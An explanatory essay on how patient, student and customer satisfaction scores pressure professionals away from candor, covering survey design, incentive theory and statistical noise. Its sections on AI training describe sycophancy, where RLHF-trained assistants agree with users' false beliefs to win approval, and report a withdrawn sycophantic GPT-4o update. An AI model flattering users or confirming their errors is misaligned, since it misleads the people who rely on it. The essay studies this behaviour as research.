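# How customer, patient and student satisfaction scores affect professional candor, and what this implies for AI assistants trained on user approval

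## What satisfaction scores are and what depends on them

A satisfaction score is calculated from the ratings that patients, students or customers give a professional or an institution. Hospitals collect these ratings after a stay, universities towards the end of a course, and ride-hailing and delivery companies after almost every job. Employers, governments and online platforms use many of these scores to decide what people earn and whether they keep their work.

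The people who give ratings are often the ones who need to hear something unwelcome. Doctors and teachers have complained for decades that anyone who depends on good ratings has a reason to say pleasant things. People now make the same complaint about AI assistants, because developers train them partly on the approval of people who read their answers.

### Candor in three cases

Candor means telling people what one judges true and useful to them, including refusals, criticism and bad news they would rather not hear.

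A man with a heavy cold asks his doctor for an antibiotic. The doctor refuses, explaining that antibiotics do not work against the viruses that cause colds and can have side effects. The prescription would have been low-value care, a treatment whose expected benefit does not justify its risk and cost. A week later, the man receives a patient satisfaction survey.

A teacher gives a student's essay a D because it makes a claim and never supports it. A colleague would have given it a B. Grading leniency means giving higher grades than the same work would earn from other teachers. The student rates the course before the semester ends.

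A couple want to put most of their retirement savings into a holiday apartment. Their financial adviser works through the figures and tells them not to buy it, because the rent will not cover the loan. They can give the adviser a star rating that evening, but it may take ten years to find out whether the advice was good.

In each case the displeasure is immediate, while the benefit comes later or is never seen (the man with the cold never knows about the rash he avoided). A doctor can be candid while refusing warmly and at length, and can also be candid but wrong. A low rating after a refusal may therefore reflect the refusal itself, how the doctor delivered it, or the doctor's poor judgment, and researchers have trouble telling these apart.

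### The main instruments

The best-known American survey is HCAHPS, the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has run it since 2006. CMS is the federal agency that administers Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65. According to its *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024), hospitals or their survey companies contact a random sample of adult patients between 48 hours and 42 days after discharge, whether or not Medicare paid for the stay. The questionnaire has 32 items, 22 of them about what happened in the hospital. CMS then applies a case-mix adjustment, a statistical correction for differences in the people served, such as age or health. The national results CMS (2026) published in July covered 3,949 hospitals, with a response rate of 23%.

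CMS's *Crosswalk of Updated HCAHPS Survey Questions to Person and Community Engagement Domain* gives the wording of the items that count toward hospital payment from fiscal 2027 to 2029. Among them are:

- "how often did doctors listen carefully to you?"
- "how often did doctors explain things in a way you could understand?"
- how often staff, before giving a new medicine, described "possible side effects in a way you could understand"
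- a rating of the hospital from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible)

No item on that list covers whether a treatment was necessary or whether what the doctor said was true, and most patients could not tell. But the item on side effects favors a kind of candor. A nurse who warns that a new pill can cause bleeding is giving the patient unwelcome news, and the hospital may score higher for it.

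HCAHPS is one of the CAHPS surveys, which the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) began developing in 1995. The version for doctors' offices covers the previous six months. In RAND's *CAHPS® Clinician & Group Survey 3.0*, its items include "how often did this provider listen carefully to you?" and similar questions about clear explanations and prompt appointments.

CAHPS designers insist that their surveys measure patient experience, not satisfaction. AHRQ's *What Is Patient Experience?* says satisfaction concerns whether care met a patient's expectations, while experience concerns whether something happened, or how often. Fry, in *What Is Patient Experience and How Does CAHPS Measure It?*, associates experience with frequency scales and "objective assessment", and satisfaction with rating scales and feelings about care.

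The distinction between patient experience and satisfaction is real, but less clean than official descriptions suggest. How often a nurse explained a medicine is close to a fact, but how often a doctor "listened carefully" is a judgment, and a patient who did not get the antibiotic he wanted may well decide that the doctor wasn't listening. The 0-to-10 rating records an opinion of the whole stay, so it isn't a measure of experience at all. A survey of patient experience may therefore pick up some of the displeasure that candor causes, though probably less than a direct question about satisfaction would.

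Hospitals and medical practices also buy surveys from private companies, most prominently Press Ganey. On its traditional questionnaires, patients rate things like a clinician's friendliness on a five-point scale from very poor to very good. Clients typically see their result as a percentile rank, the share of comparable professionals or institutions that score lower.

Universities use the student evaluation of teaching (SET), a questionnaire on which students rate a course and its teacher, usually before they receive their final grades. There is no standard national form, but a typical one has students agree or disagree that the instructor explained the material clearly and graded fairly, and then rate the teaching overall. Customer star ratings are cruder still, since customers just tap one to five stars, often without being asked a question.

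### What a good or bad score is worth

Medicare pays a hospital a set amount for each stay, depending mainly on the diagnosis. Under its Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program, it withholds part of that base payment and redistributes the money according to hospitals' performance. The regulation, *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts* (eCFR, 2012), set the withheld share at 1% for fiscal 2013 and raised it in steps to 2% from fiscal 2017 onward. The *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), from the hospital finance managers' association HFMA, puts the total withheld at about $1.9 billion for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

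The HCAHPS patient survey determines a quarter of each hospital's performance score. Clinical outcomes, safety and spending each determine another quarter, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024). Patients' answers therefore count as much as all the clinical outcome measures combined, which are five death rates and a surgical complication rate. According to CMS's *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP* (2024), points depend on the top-box score, the percentage of respondents who chose the most favorable answer.

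If a hospital receives $100 million a year in base payments, Medicare withholds $2 million, and a quarter of that, $500,000 or 0.5% of base payments, depends on the survey. Under the scoring rules that HFMA describes, the three questions about doctors directly account for up to about 13 of the survey's 100 points, or about $67,000. CMS's *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program* notes that a hospital may earn back more than Medicare withheld, so the difference in payment between a very good and a very bad score can be larger than these amounts. It is still a small part of any hospital's budget. The scores also put pressure on hospitals through their reputations, because CMS publishes them, with star ratings, on a website where patients compare hospitals.

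None of this money goes directly to or from an individual doctor. CMS built HCAHPS to compare hospitals, and the questionnaire does not identify staff. Writing for CMS in *The HCAHPS Survey, Pain Management, and Opioid Misuse*, Tefera and Lehrman (2016) said the agency strongly opposes using the survey to judge particular doctors or nurses, and conceded that it "can discourage inappropriate use but cannot prevent it". A hospital can match answers to its own records to work out who treated each patient.

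Employers tie part of clinicians' own pay to ratings, but the figures here are less certain. Harrop (2026), in *Does the quality element of your provider compensation effectively drive behavior change*, reports data from the Medical Group Management Association, a body for practice managers. Quality and patient experience together made up about 4.6% of primary care physicians' pay in 2024, up from 2.9% a year earlier. Patient ratings alone must account for less than this combined share. For specialists, the quality share was between 2.3% and 2.6%.

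In a survey of 7,322 physicians by the medical website Medscape, summarized in Becker's ASC Review's *Physicians cashing in*, 26% named patient satisfaction as a factor in their bonus, while 60% named the volume of work they did. The average bonus in 2024 was $48,000.

Harrop and Pierce report opposite trends. Harrop describes slow growth, with quality measures included in about 26% of pay arrangements in 2020 and more than 38% in 2024. Pierce, in *Physician Compensation Increasingly Tied to Productivity, Data Finds*, looks at contracts handled by the recruiting firm AMN Healthcare. Among those offering a bonus, the share that used quality measures, including patient satisfaction, fell from 64% in 2019–20 to 16% in 2024–25. Harrop's figures cover pay across medical groups, while Pierce's cover offers to new recruits through a single firm, which may explain part of the gap. In the AMN contracts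 that used quality measures, 16% of total pay depended on them. Patient ratings therefore probably affect a few percent of income at most for most American physicians, and a good deal more for a minority.

Medicare's payment program for clinicians, the Merit-based Incentive Payment System, adds little pressure. AHRQ's *CAHPS Clinician & Group Survey* lists the patient survey as an optional measure for group practices in the program.

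Each university decides how much weight to give student evaluations of teaching (SET), so no single percentage applies to all university teachers. Committees that decide on tenure (a permanent post) and promotion commonly read SET results alongside research and other evidence of teaching. Poor scores are often a greater risk for lecturers on short contracts, who may have little research to offset them when their contracts come up for renewal.

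Gig workers, who take single jobs through an app, can lose the most from poor ratings. Uber sets a minimum average rating for drivers in each city and can bar those who fall below it from the app, whereas a physician with poor ratings loses part of a bonus. On other platforms, a high rating brings earlier or better offers of work.

### Why ask the people served at all

There is good reason to collect these ratings, because some facts about a service are available only to the person who received it. AHRQ says in *About the CAHPS Program and Surveys* that it limits the questions to what consumers are "best qualified to assess", such as how well clinicians communicate and how easy it is to get care. Students likewise know whether a lecturer turned up and could be understood, and passengers know whether the driver was looking at a phone.

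Patients also catch errors. AHRQ reproduces a comment from a parent whose son left the hospital with a drug he was allergic to, although the allergy was in his medical record. And without ratings, professionals hold almost all the power. CMS says it publishes HCAHPS results to increase accountability, allow fair comparison between hospitals and give them an incentive to improve.

Good ratings may even go with good medicine. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, reviewed the research and found that better patient experience tends to accompany closer adherence to treatment, better clinical outcomes and safer hospitals. They concluded that there is "no inherent trade-off" between good patient experience and good clinical performance. Several of them had a stake in the surveys. Lehrman, for example,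 was a CMS analyst who worked on HCAHPS. A larger limitation is that these findings are associations. A hospital whose staff communicate well could have both better ratings and better outcomes, even if clinicians there still get worse ratings when they refuse a prescription.

### How developers train an AI assistant on approval

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT starts out as a language model that has learned to continue text. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the basic version, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores represents the predicted chance that a person would prefer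 one answer to the other. In the usual formula, equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means a 73% chance. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many rounds of this shape the assistant around predicted approval, though no person reads most of the answers.

The choices may come from paid raters following written guidelines, or from the users themselves. A user approval signal is any reaction that shows a user likes an answer, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Approval is seldom the only training signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture of signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the weights given to each shape the result. Training on approval risks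 sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Shortly before publishing that account, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model because it was sycophantic. A user who asks whether a business plan is sound, and then rates the reply, is in much the same position as the couple rating their financial adviser.

### Two questions to keep apart

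Whether candor lowers scores and whether scores change what professionals say are separate questions, though people who argue about ratings often treat them as one. Doctors might lose points with every refusal and still refuse, because a few percent of pay is a weak reason to prescribe a useless drug. It is also possible that refusals have no effect on scores, but doctors give in because they wrongly believe otherwise.

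The two questions also need different evidence. To learn whether candor lowers scores, researchers can compare ratings of visits in which the doctor refused a request with ratings of visits in which the doctor agreed. That comparison cannot show whether the doctor would have answered differently if nobody had been rating the visit. To learn that, researchers need cases where the stakes change, such as when a hospital starts to base pay on ratings or a university stops counting them.

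## Theory: what to expect when people grade the experts who advise them

Economists have mostly studied the second question, whether scores change what professionals say. They assume that professionals lose something by being candid and work out how a self-interested one would act. The simplest version multiplies the drop in a professional's score by the money attached to each point. If refusing to prescribe a useless drug lowers a doctor's yearly average by a hundredth of a point, and her employer pays $2,000 per point, the refusal costs her $20. She will still refuse if sparing the patient the drug matters more to her than $20.

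### Advice as a credence good

A buyer can judge a table before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it, but cannot judge some services even after receiving them. Economists call these services credence goods because the buyer has to take their quality on trust.

Medical advice is a standard example, because a patient's own experience can mislead him about whether the advice was good. A man with a cold will probably get better within a week or two, with or without an antibiotic. If his doctor prescribes one, he may well credit the pills. If she refuses, he may think she could have spared him a week of coughing.

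The usual worry about credence goods is that sellers profit from recommending too much, as when a garage replaces a sound gearbox. Ratings extend the problem to professionals who don't profit directly from what they recommend. A salaried doctor earns nothing from a prescription, but she may gain if the patient rates her well.

Few services are purely credence goods. A patient's overall rating of a visit combines things he can judge, such as the wait and the explanations, with the quality of the medical care, which he can't. The doctor has limited time to divide among them.

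### Paying for the part that someone can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker who divides attention among several tasks. The employer has a noisy measure of some tasks and no measure of others, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the measure. Every task is equally taxing per unit of attention. The worker likes working up to a point, so will make some effort even for a fixed wage alone.

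One of their examples is a builder remodeling a home. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his "courtesy, attention to detail, or helpful advice". Suppose the job is worthless without some effort on these. Then even the smallest bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all his effort into finishing on time, because both kinds of work are equally demanding but only punctuality earns him more. On a fixed wage, he works as long as he finds comfortable and is willing to divide his time as the homeowner asks. The homeowner therefore does best to offer no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind an uncertain income.

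That result depends on extreme assumptions. In the more general version, the right bonus depends on whether work on one task makes work on the other harder or easier. Suppose a teacher teaches basic skills, which tests measure perfectly, and reasoning, which is equally valuable but which tests don't measure at all. If extra work on basic skills makes further work on reasoning harder, but only half as much as extra work on reasoning would, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula sets the bonus at half of what the basic skills are worth. If it makes further work on reasoning easier by the same amount, the bonus should be one and a half times what the basic skills are worth.

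The model doesn't predict that every patient survey harms candor. Listening carefully, which the surveys reward, may well make candor easier, because a doctor who has listened knows how to explain a refusal. In a rushed visit, though, listening and candor may compete for time. The punctuality bonus discourages the builder from giving good advice only because advice takes time, whereas a refusal may annoy the patient and lower the doctor's score however much time the doctor has.

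One remedy in the paper is to split jobs, giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A university could do this by having someone other than the lecturer mark the essays. Employers may not follow such advice closely. Prendergast (1999) surveyed the research in *The Provision of Incentives in Firms* and found considerable evidence that people respond to performance pay, but less evidence that firms design contracts as the theory predicts.

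### Yes-men

An adviser can also shift what he says towards the opinion of the person grading him. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that this can happen even when the boss is not vain, because the firm wants its workers to make an effort and can check their work only against a supervisor's judgment.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the mechanism. A boss wants to know some number, such as the best price for a product. The worker can get a good estimate by researching it, and the boss has a rougher one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the worker for coming close to his own estimate. This works as long as the worker doesn't know the boss's estimate, because his best way of matching it is to get near the truth. But if his research points to $80 and he hears that the boss thinks $60, he earns the most by reporting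 $60, and the boss learns nothing. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep its workers honest.

The post also raises the good objection that a sensible boss in the model hides his opinion until the report is in, while real bosses with yes-men tend to announce theirs. The model may fit clients better than the bosses it was meant for, because clients can hardly ask for help without showing what they think. The man with the cold asks for an antibiotic by name, and the couple arrive already wanting the apartment.

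Other economists dispute how general the problem is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, found that an employer could get both effort and honesty from a worker with an optimally designed contract. A bonus for high star ratings is a much cruder contract. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, described an opposite temptation. If only the adviser knows how good his information is, he may disagree in order to look talented. A consultant who contradicts every client might be doing this, which would be no more candid than flattery.

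### Who complains, and about what

In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) showed why complaints can mislead, even though they seem a better check than general ratings because they point to particular mistakes. He considered officials in a broad sense, including people who approve medical procedures, give grades or make arrests. Their clients want the benefit whether or not they should have it, so they complain about wrongful refusals but not about wrongful approvals.

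Suppose 100 people each make a request, and 30 of the requests are unwarranted. An official who grants all 100 makes 30 errors, and nobody complains. A careful colleague judges nine in ten requests of each kind correctly, so she wrongly refuses 7 of the 70 warranted requests and wrongly grants 3 of the 30 unwarranted ones.

| | Errors | Complaints about wrongful refusals | Low ratings, if every refused client is displeased |
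|---|---|---|---|
| Grants everything | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful official | 10 | 7 | 34 |

The careful official makes a third as many errors but looks worse on both measures. Low ratings are less informative than complaints. In Prendergast's model, the client knows whether a refusal was right, complaining takes a little effort, and an investigation always uncovers the truth, so nobody contests a correct refusal. Nobody investigates the ratings in a satisfaction survey, so a patient whom the doctor was right to refuse can rate her as low as one she wrongly refused. Because the advice is a credence good, the patient may not know whether the refusal was right.

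The official in the model loses something only if an investigation proves her wrong. When her evidence says that she should refuse, she compares two risks. If she refuses, she may be mistaken, and then the client will complain. If she gives in, she is probably making a mistake, but only a routine audit can catch it. Writing *q* for the chance that her judgment is right, she refuses honestly only if

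(1 − *q*) × chance of investigation after a complaint ≤ *q* × chance of an audit after a grant.

If an official is right 90% of the time and her employer investigates every complaint, the left side is 10%, so the employer has to audit at least 11% of the requests she grants. In Prendergast's example, where the cost of checking rises with the square of how often the employer checks, an employer who thought only about catching errors would audit 10%, which is slightly too few. The gap widens as the official's judgment gets worse. If she is right 60% of the time, the required audit rate is 67%, but the same employer would choose 40%.

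The remedies look like bad management. The employer audits more uncontested cases and ignores some complaints it knows are valid, so that officials are less afraid to refuse. For the official who is right 60% of the time, Prendergast's equations imply investigating about 79% of complaints and auditing about 53% of grants. In that example, the employer checks more cases overall but corrects fewer mistakes. Prendergast also predicts slower decisions, because officials who have waited for more evidence are less afraid of being wrong.

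His evidence comes from the Los Angeles Police Department, which began taking all complaints against officers seriously in 1998. Over the next few years, it suspended or fired more than 10% of its officers, compared with under 0.05% a year before the change. By 2001, narcotics arrests had fallen by about half. That fits the model, but it is a before-and-after comparison in one city, and officers may have stopped making some arrests that they should never have made.

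The model also assumes that only the client can complain. When the police let a suspect go, however, a crime victim can protest, so complaints can expose wrongful releases as well as wrongful arrests. Prendergast thinks his argument applies best where the people harmed by a wrongful favor don't know about it. For example, needless antibiotics help breed resistant bacteria, but people who later catch those bacteria will never trace the infection to one prescription.

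### A theorem about trained assistants

The mathematics is more exact for AI assistants trained on people's choices between answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) asked when this training makes an assistant agree more often with users' false beliefs. In their idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e* raised to β × reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A larger β means training pushes harder towards high rewards.

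Their theorem gives the resulting change in any behavior. For agreement it is

change in agreement = covariance of agreement with *e*^(β × reward) ÷ average of *e*^(β × reward),

where both the covariance and the average describe the model before this training. Agreement with a false belief therefore rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to have a higher exponentiated reward than correcting ones.

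Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake in 40% of its answers. Each agreeing answer earns a reward of 1.0 and each correcting answer 0.5. At β = 1, agreeing answers get a weight of about 2.72 and correcting answers about 1.65, so the new share of agreement is 0.4 × 2.72 ÷ (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6 × 1.65), or about 52%. With the same rewards, the share is 64% at β = 2 and 83% at β = 4.

A model that starts out confident in the facts changes much less. With the same rewards and β = 4, a model that initially agrees in only 1% of its answers ends up agreeing in about 7%.

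The exponent matters because comparing average rewards can wrongly predict which answers training will favor. Suppose agreeing answers always earn 1, while a tenth of correcting answers are brilliant and earn 3 and the rest earn 0. Agreeing answers have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.3, and at β = 0.5 their share rises from 40% to 45%. At β = 2 their share instead falls to 11%, because strong training favors the few brilliant corrections over everything else. Average rewards are a reliable guide only when β is small.

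### Where the bias comes from

Training amplifies a tilt in the rewards, which Shapira and colleagues trace to the people who compare answers. Under the usual formula for reward models, a half-point gap in reward means that raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. In the example above, that moderate preference becomes 83% agreement at β = 4.

Agreement can win most comparisons and still receive a lower average reward than correction, because the reward reflects the odds in each comparison and lopsided defeats weigh heavily. If nine tenths of the agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the rest are so fawning that they lose 99 times in 100, agreement wins 54% of all comparisons but has the lower average reward.

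The paper offers two reasons why raters might prefer agreement. They may favor an answer that seems kind to the user, even when they don't share the user's belief. Or they may hold the same mistaken belief. If the second reason matters much, an assistant should become more sycophantic when people judge the answers to their own questions, as users do when they rate their own conversations. Shapira and colleagues present this as a conjecture and did not test it.

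Their proposed correction is an agreement penalty, an amount the developer subtracts from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the 40% example, this penalty is 0.5 at every β. Answers that endorse the false belief then earn the same reward as answers that correct it, and agreement stays at 40%. The penalty therefore doesn't reduce any sycophancy the model had at the start.

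The penalty is harder to apply than to derive, because the developer needs a program that detects agreement and has to know which beliefs are false. An assistant can endorse a belief just by choosing which facts to mention, and training against an imperfect detector may teach it to agree in ways the detector misses. The paper did not test the penalty, but it cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

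The experiments tested the mechanism instead. The researchers added a user's mistaken guess, or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", to factual questions. In one example, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and guesses that it does. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user. Publicly available reward models then scored the answers.

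The reward models scored the correction higher on most questions, but on roughly 30 to 40% the agreeing answers had the higher average score. A developer who trains on such rewards would be teaching the assistant to confirm mistakes on those questions.

In a second test, the researchers had an assistant write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on the questions where the rewards had favored it and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. They also found that one model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

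These results support the predicted direction of the effect, but they are weaker evidence of its size. The reward models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and developers' own are often much larger. The two sets of instructions may also have produced different styles, so some of the gap could come from the reward models giving higher scores to encouraging or confident prose.

### When the models predict no distortion

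All of these predictions assume that what clients reward differs from what would serve them. In *Consumers and Agency Problems*, Prendergast (2002) argues that when consumers want the same outcome as the employer, their feedback improves decisions and giving them more information always helps, but that their feedback can do harm when they want something different. In his complaint model, an official would have no reason to give in to a client who reported every error, including those in the client's own favor.

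The theorem about training is likewise neutral between agreement and correction, so raters who value correction get an assistant that corrects them. If correcting answers earn 1.0 and agreeing ones 0.5, the same procedure at β = 4 cuts agreement from 40% to 8%.

Distortion should therefore be smallest where clients soon find out whether the advice was good. A user who asks an assistant for a short program can run it before rating the answer, but the couple with the holiday apartment rate their adviser ten years before they find out whether the advice was good. Distortion should also be small where clients value candor for itself and think better of a doctor who refuses them honestly. We cannot learn from theory how common such clients are, which is why studies of ratings after refusals matter.

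Professionals may also dislike deceiving people enough to be honest when lying would benefit them. Hafalir and Menzies (2022) added an aversion to lying to the standard model of incentive pay, and found that if it is strong enough, the employer can offer a contract that works as well as if nothing were hidden. They also suggest that widespread incentive contracts could weaken this aversion by signaling to people that their employers don't trust them. The suggestion is theoretical, but if it is right, a hospital that starts paying its doctors for high ratings could weaken the scruples that had kept them candid.

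## How scores are calculated, and how much of them is noise

Real scores are less predictable than those in the previous section's models, which assume that professionals can roughly foresee how a refusal will affect their ratings. When few people reply, scores vary considerably by chance, and the usual ways of calculating them can turn a slight difference in answers into a large difference in rank.

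### From answers to a score

CMS's *Technical Notes for HCAHPS Star Ratings* (2026) give an example in which five patients say how often staff kept their room clean. Three answer "always", one "usually" and one "sometimes". The top-box score is 60%, because three of the five chose the most favorable answer.

CMS also calculates a linear score, which uses every answer. It numbers the answers from 1 for "never" to 4 for "always", averages them and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100. The average here is 3.4, so the linear score before adjustments is 100 × (3.4 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1) = 80.

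If the patient who answered "sometimes" had answered "usually", the linear score would have been 87, but the top-box score would have stayed at 60%. Emergency Physicians Monthly's *Are Press Ganey Statistics Reliable?* points out that for an administrator who wants scores near the top, a five-point scale amounts to "one passing grade and four failing grades". A patient who ticks "good" instead of "very good" may well mean it as a compliment.

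CMS publishes top-box scores because its testing showed that they help patients most in comparing hospitals.

### Allowing for who the patients are

Some patients give lower ratings no matter who treats them, and case-mix adjustment is meant to correct for this. In one example, CMS (2026) adds 12.92 percentage points for a patient in poor health relative to one in excellent health. Patients rate their health on five levels, so the adjustment is about 3.2 points for each step down. A hospital whose patients are half a level less healthy than the national average would gain about 1.6 points.

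CMS also adjusts for age, education, mental health, language, the type of care and how late the patient replied. It does not adjust for whether patients wanted something their doctor refused, so a hospital where many people ask for unwarranted prescriptions gets no adjustment for having patients who are harder to satisfy.

Users of private surveys may correct for fewer factors. Liao, Chung and colleagues, in *The association between Asian patient race/ethnicity and lower satisfaction scores*, analyzed about 247,000 Press Ganey surveys from two health care organizations in northern California. At the larger one, 82% of white patients and 66% of Asian patients gave the top answer when asked whether they would recommend their clinician. Clinicians with more Asian patients had lower average scores. But among white patients alone, and among Asian patients alone, scores did not fall significantly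 as a clinician's share of Asian patients grew. This suggests that the lower averages came mostly from which patients were answering, and few practices adjust for that.

### From a score to a rank

Employers often convert the score into a percentile rank. This works poorly when most answers are at the top of the scale, which statisticians call a ceiling effect. If patients give full marks to both good and superb visits, the survey cannot distinguish them, and ranks depend on the few patients who gave lower marks.

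*Psychometric properties of the Press Ganey® Outpatient Medical Practice Survey* (Presson, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined 34,503 surveys from the University of Utah's clinics. Depending on the question, between 55% and 84% of patients chose "very good", the highest rating, and 29% of the surveys had a perfect total score. The paper cites similar results for the CAHPS survey of doctors' offices, where 40 to 95% of answers were the highest possible.

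When Presson and colleagues ranked single questionnaires, a total of 99.5 out of 100 fell at only about the 71st percentile, so losing half a point from a perfect score could lower the ranking by 29 percentile points. A drop this large is realistic for a clinician with one or two replies in a quarter, but much less so for one with fifty, whose average will almost never be perfect.

Clinicians' average scores are also close together. On a sample scorecard in the Washington University Faculty Practice Plan's *Press Ganey Provider Scorecard Information* (2022), a doctor needed an average of about 90 to rank above the 50th percentile. A doctor reports in *The Rheumatologist* that his division scored nearly 90% in one quarter and ranked below the 50th percentile, then scored 92% in another quarter and ranked at the 92nd. Liao and colleagues found that in Press Ganey's national tables, a three-point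 drop in average score moved a clinician from the 58th percentile to the 18th.

Percentile ranking also puts half of all clinicians below the median even if they all do excellent work. In *Patient Experience of Care Surveys*, the American College of Emergency Physicians says it wants employers to stop using percentile ranking and instead compare scores with a standard they set in advance.

### Luck in small samples

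Suppose 80% of a clinician's patients would give her the top answer if all of them replied, but only 50 patients reply. Her score will vary by chance depending on which patients those are. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50), or 5.7 percentage points. About a third of the time, her score will be off by more than that.

Suppose she is exactly average, and her peers' scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. If chance moves her score by one standard error, she will land 1.4 standard deviations from the average, at about the 92nd percentile if her score goes up or the 8th if it goes down.

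This assumes that luck barely affects her peers' scores, as if each of them had thousands of replies. If they also have 50 replies each, luck widens the spread of their scores to about 6.9 points, and the same error can move her to the 79th percentile in a lucky year or the 21st in an unlucky one, which is still a difference of 58 percentile points.

Actual reports show swings like these. MDedge, a medical news site, describes a hospital department that received 8 to 10 replies a month, fewer than Press Ganey requires. It ranked in the 1st percentile one month and the 99th two months later. In a study of 242 emergency physicians reported by Healthcare Dive, some went from the 20th percentile to the 80th and then the 30th in successive months. Health Data Management's *Value of ED patient experience data falling short* reports that Press Ganey had "significant concerns" about the study. Neither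 Press Ganey nor the study's senior author, who worked for a group that employs emergency physicians, is neutral.

### How many surveys are enough

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between clinicians. At a reliability of 0.7, 30% of the variation is chance. Authorities on medical assessment treat 0.7 or 0.8 as the minimum.

Most variation in ratings comes from patients rating the same doctor differently. In *Understanding high and low patient experience scores in primary care*, which covered 105 general practitioners, differences between doctors accounted for 6.4% of the variation in communication ratings, while patients and random error accounted for 91.9%. Averaging reduces this noise because patients' quirks tend to cancel out. Reliability reached 0.7 with about 27 ratings per doctor and 0.8 with 46, and all but 10 of the doctors had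 at least 46.

*Reliability of Physician-Level Measures of Patient Experience in Primary Care* found that many more patients were needed per doctor. It covered 1,319 visits to 56 doctors at a California practice. With the standard CAHPS adjustments, doctors accounted for 6.1% of the variation in scores, and a reliability of 0.9 required 138 patients per doctor. After further adjustments, including for patients' personality, satisfaction with life and attitudes to health care, the doctors' share fell to 3.4% and the number of patients needed rose to 255. The further adjustments also moved eight of the 56 doctors into or out of the top or bottom quarter of the rankings.

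The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they use different thresholds. If *s* is the share of variation that comes from clinicians and *R* is the reliability an employer wants, then

surveys needed per clinician = *R* ÷ (1 − *R*) × (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*.

| Share of variation from clinicians | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1% (standard adjustment) | 36 | 62 | 138 |
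| 3.4% (fuller adjustment) | 66 | 114 | 255 |
| 1% (the clinician with 50 replies) | 231 | 396 | 891 |

The last row shows that the example of the clinician with 50 replies is a hard case, because doctors barely differ in it. *Measuring Patients' Experiences with Individual Primary Care Physicians* (Commonwealth Fund, 2006) reports a result more favorable to the surveys. In a study of 9,625 patients of 215 physicians, scores were highly reliable with 45 patients per physician. Many practices could reach that number in a year.

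A survey's wording may also affect how reliable its scores are. *Does an "EZ" Survey Improve the Data Quality* compared version 3.1 of the CAHPS survey for doctors' offices with a simplified one. The estimated reliability of the communication scores was zero on the standard survey and 0.47 on the simplified one. The published figures imply only six to eight replies per clinician, so both estimates are rough.

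A reliable score can still misrepresent quality. A doctor who grants every request might get high ratings from patients year after year, and that consistency would count as statistical reliability.

### Who replies

Most patients don't reply to the surveys, but all these calculations treat those who do as a random sample. The response rate was 12.6% at the Utah clinics and between 3% and 16% in the emergency department study. At the larger California organization, Liao and colleagues found that 22.7% of white patients replied, compared with 11.8% of Asian patients.

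Arvind Venkat, the emergency study's senior author, warned that only very happy and very unhappy patients may answer a survey. *A demonstration of the impact of response bias* suggests instead that less satisfied patients are less likely to reply. In a large health plan, doctors with higher response rates had higher average ratings. A simulation indicated that missing replies can make satisfaction look better than it is, especially for the doctors with the lowest scores. CMS raises scores slightly to allow for late replies, which suggests that less satisfied patients are also slower to answer.

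A refusal lowers a doctor's score less than it would if every patient replied when annoyed patients tend to throw the survey away, and more when they are the most likely to reply.

### Misranked teachers

In *Unbiased, reliable, and valid student evaluations can still be unfair*, Esarey and Valdes (2020) simulated student evaluations of teaching (SETs) with none of the faults that critics usually complain about. Each of the million simulated teachers had a true teaching quality and an SET score. The scores were perfectly stable, were not biased against any group, and correlated with quality at 0.4, roughly the highest correlation that research supports.

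In almost 37% of pairs of teachers, the worse teacher had the higher score. To cut this error rate to 10%, a university would have to ignore any gap smaller than 39 percentile points. Cutting it to 5% required a gap of about 54 points, and only about 21% of pairs were that far apart. Among teachers in the bottom fifth by score, more than 27% were better than the median teacher. Among those above the 95th percentile, whom a university might pick for a teaching prize, more than 18% were no better than the median.

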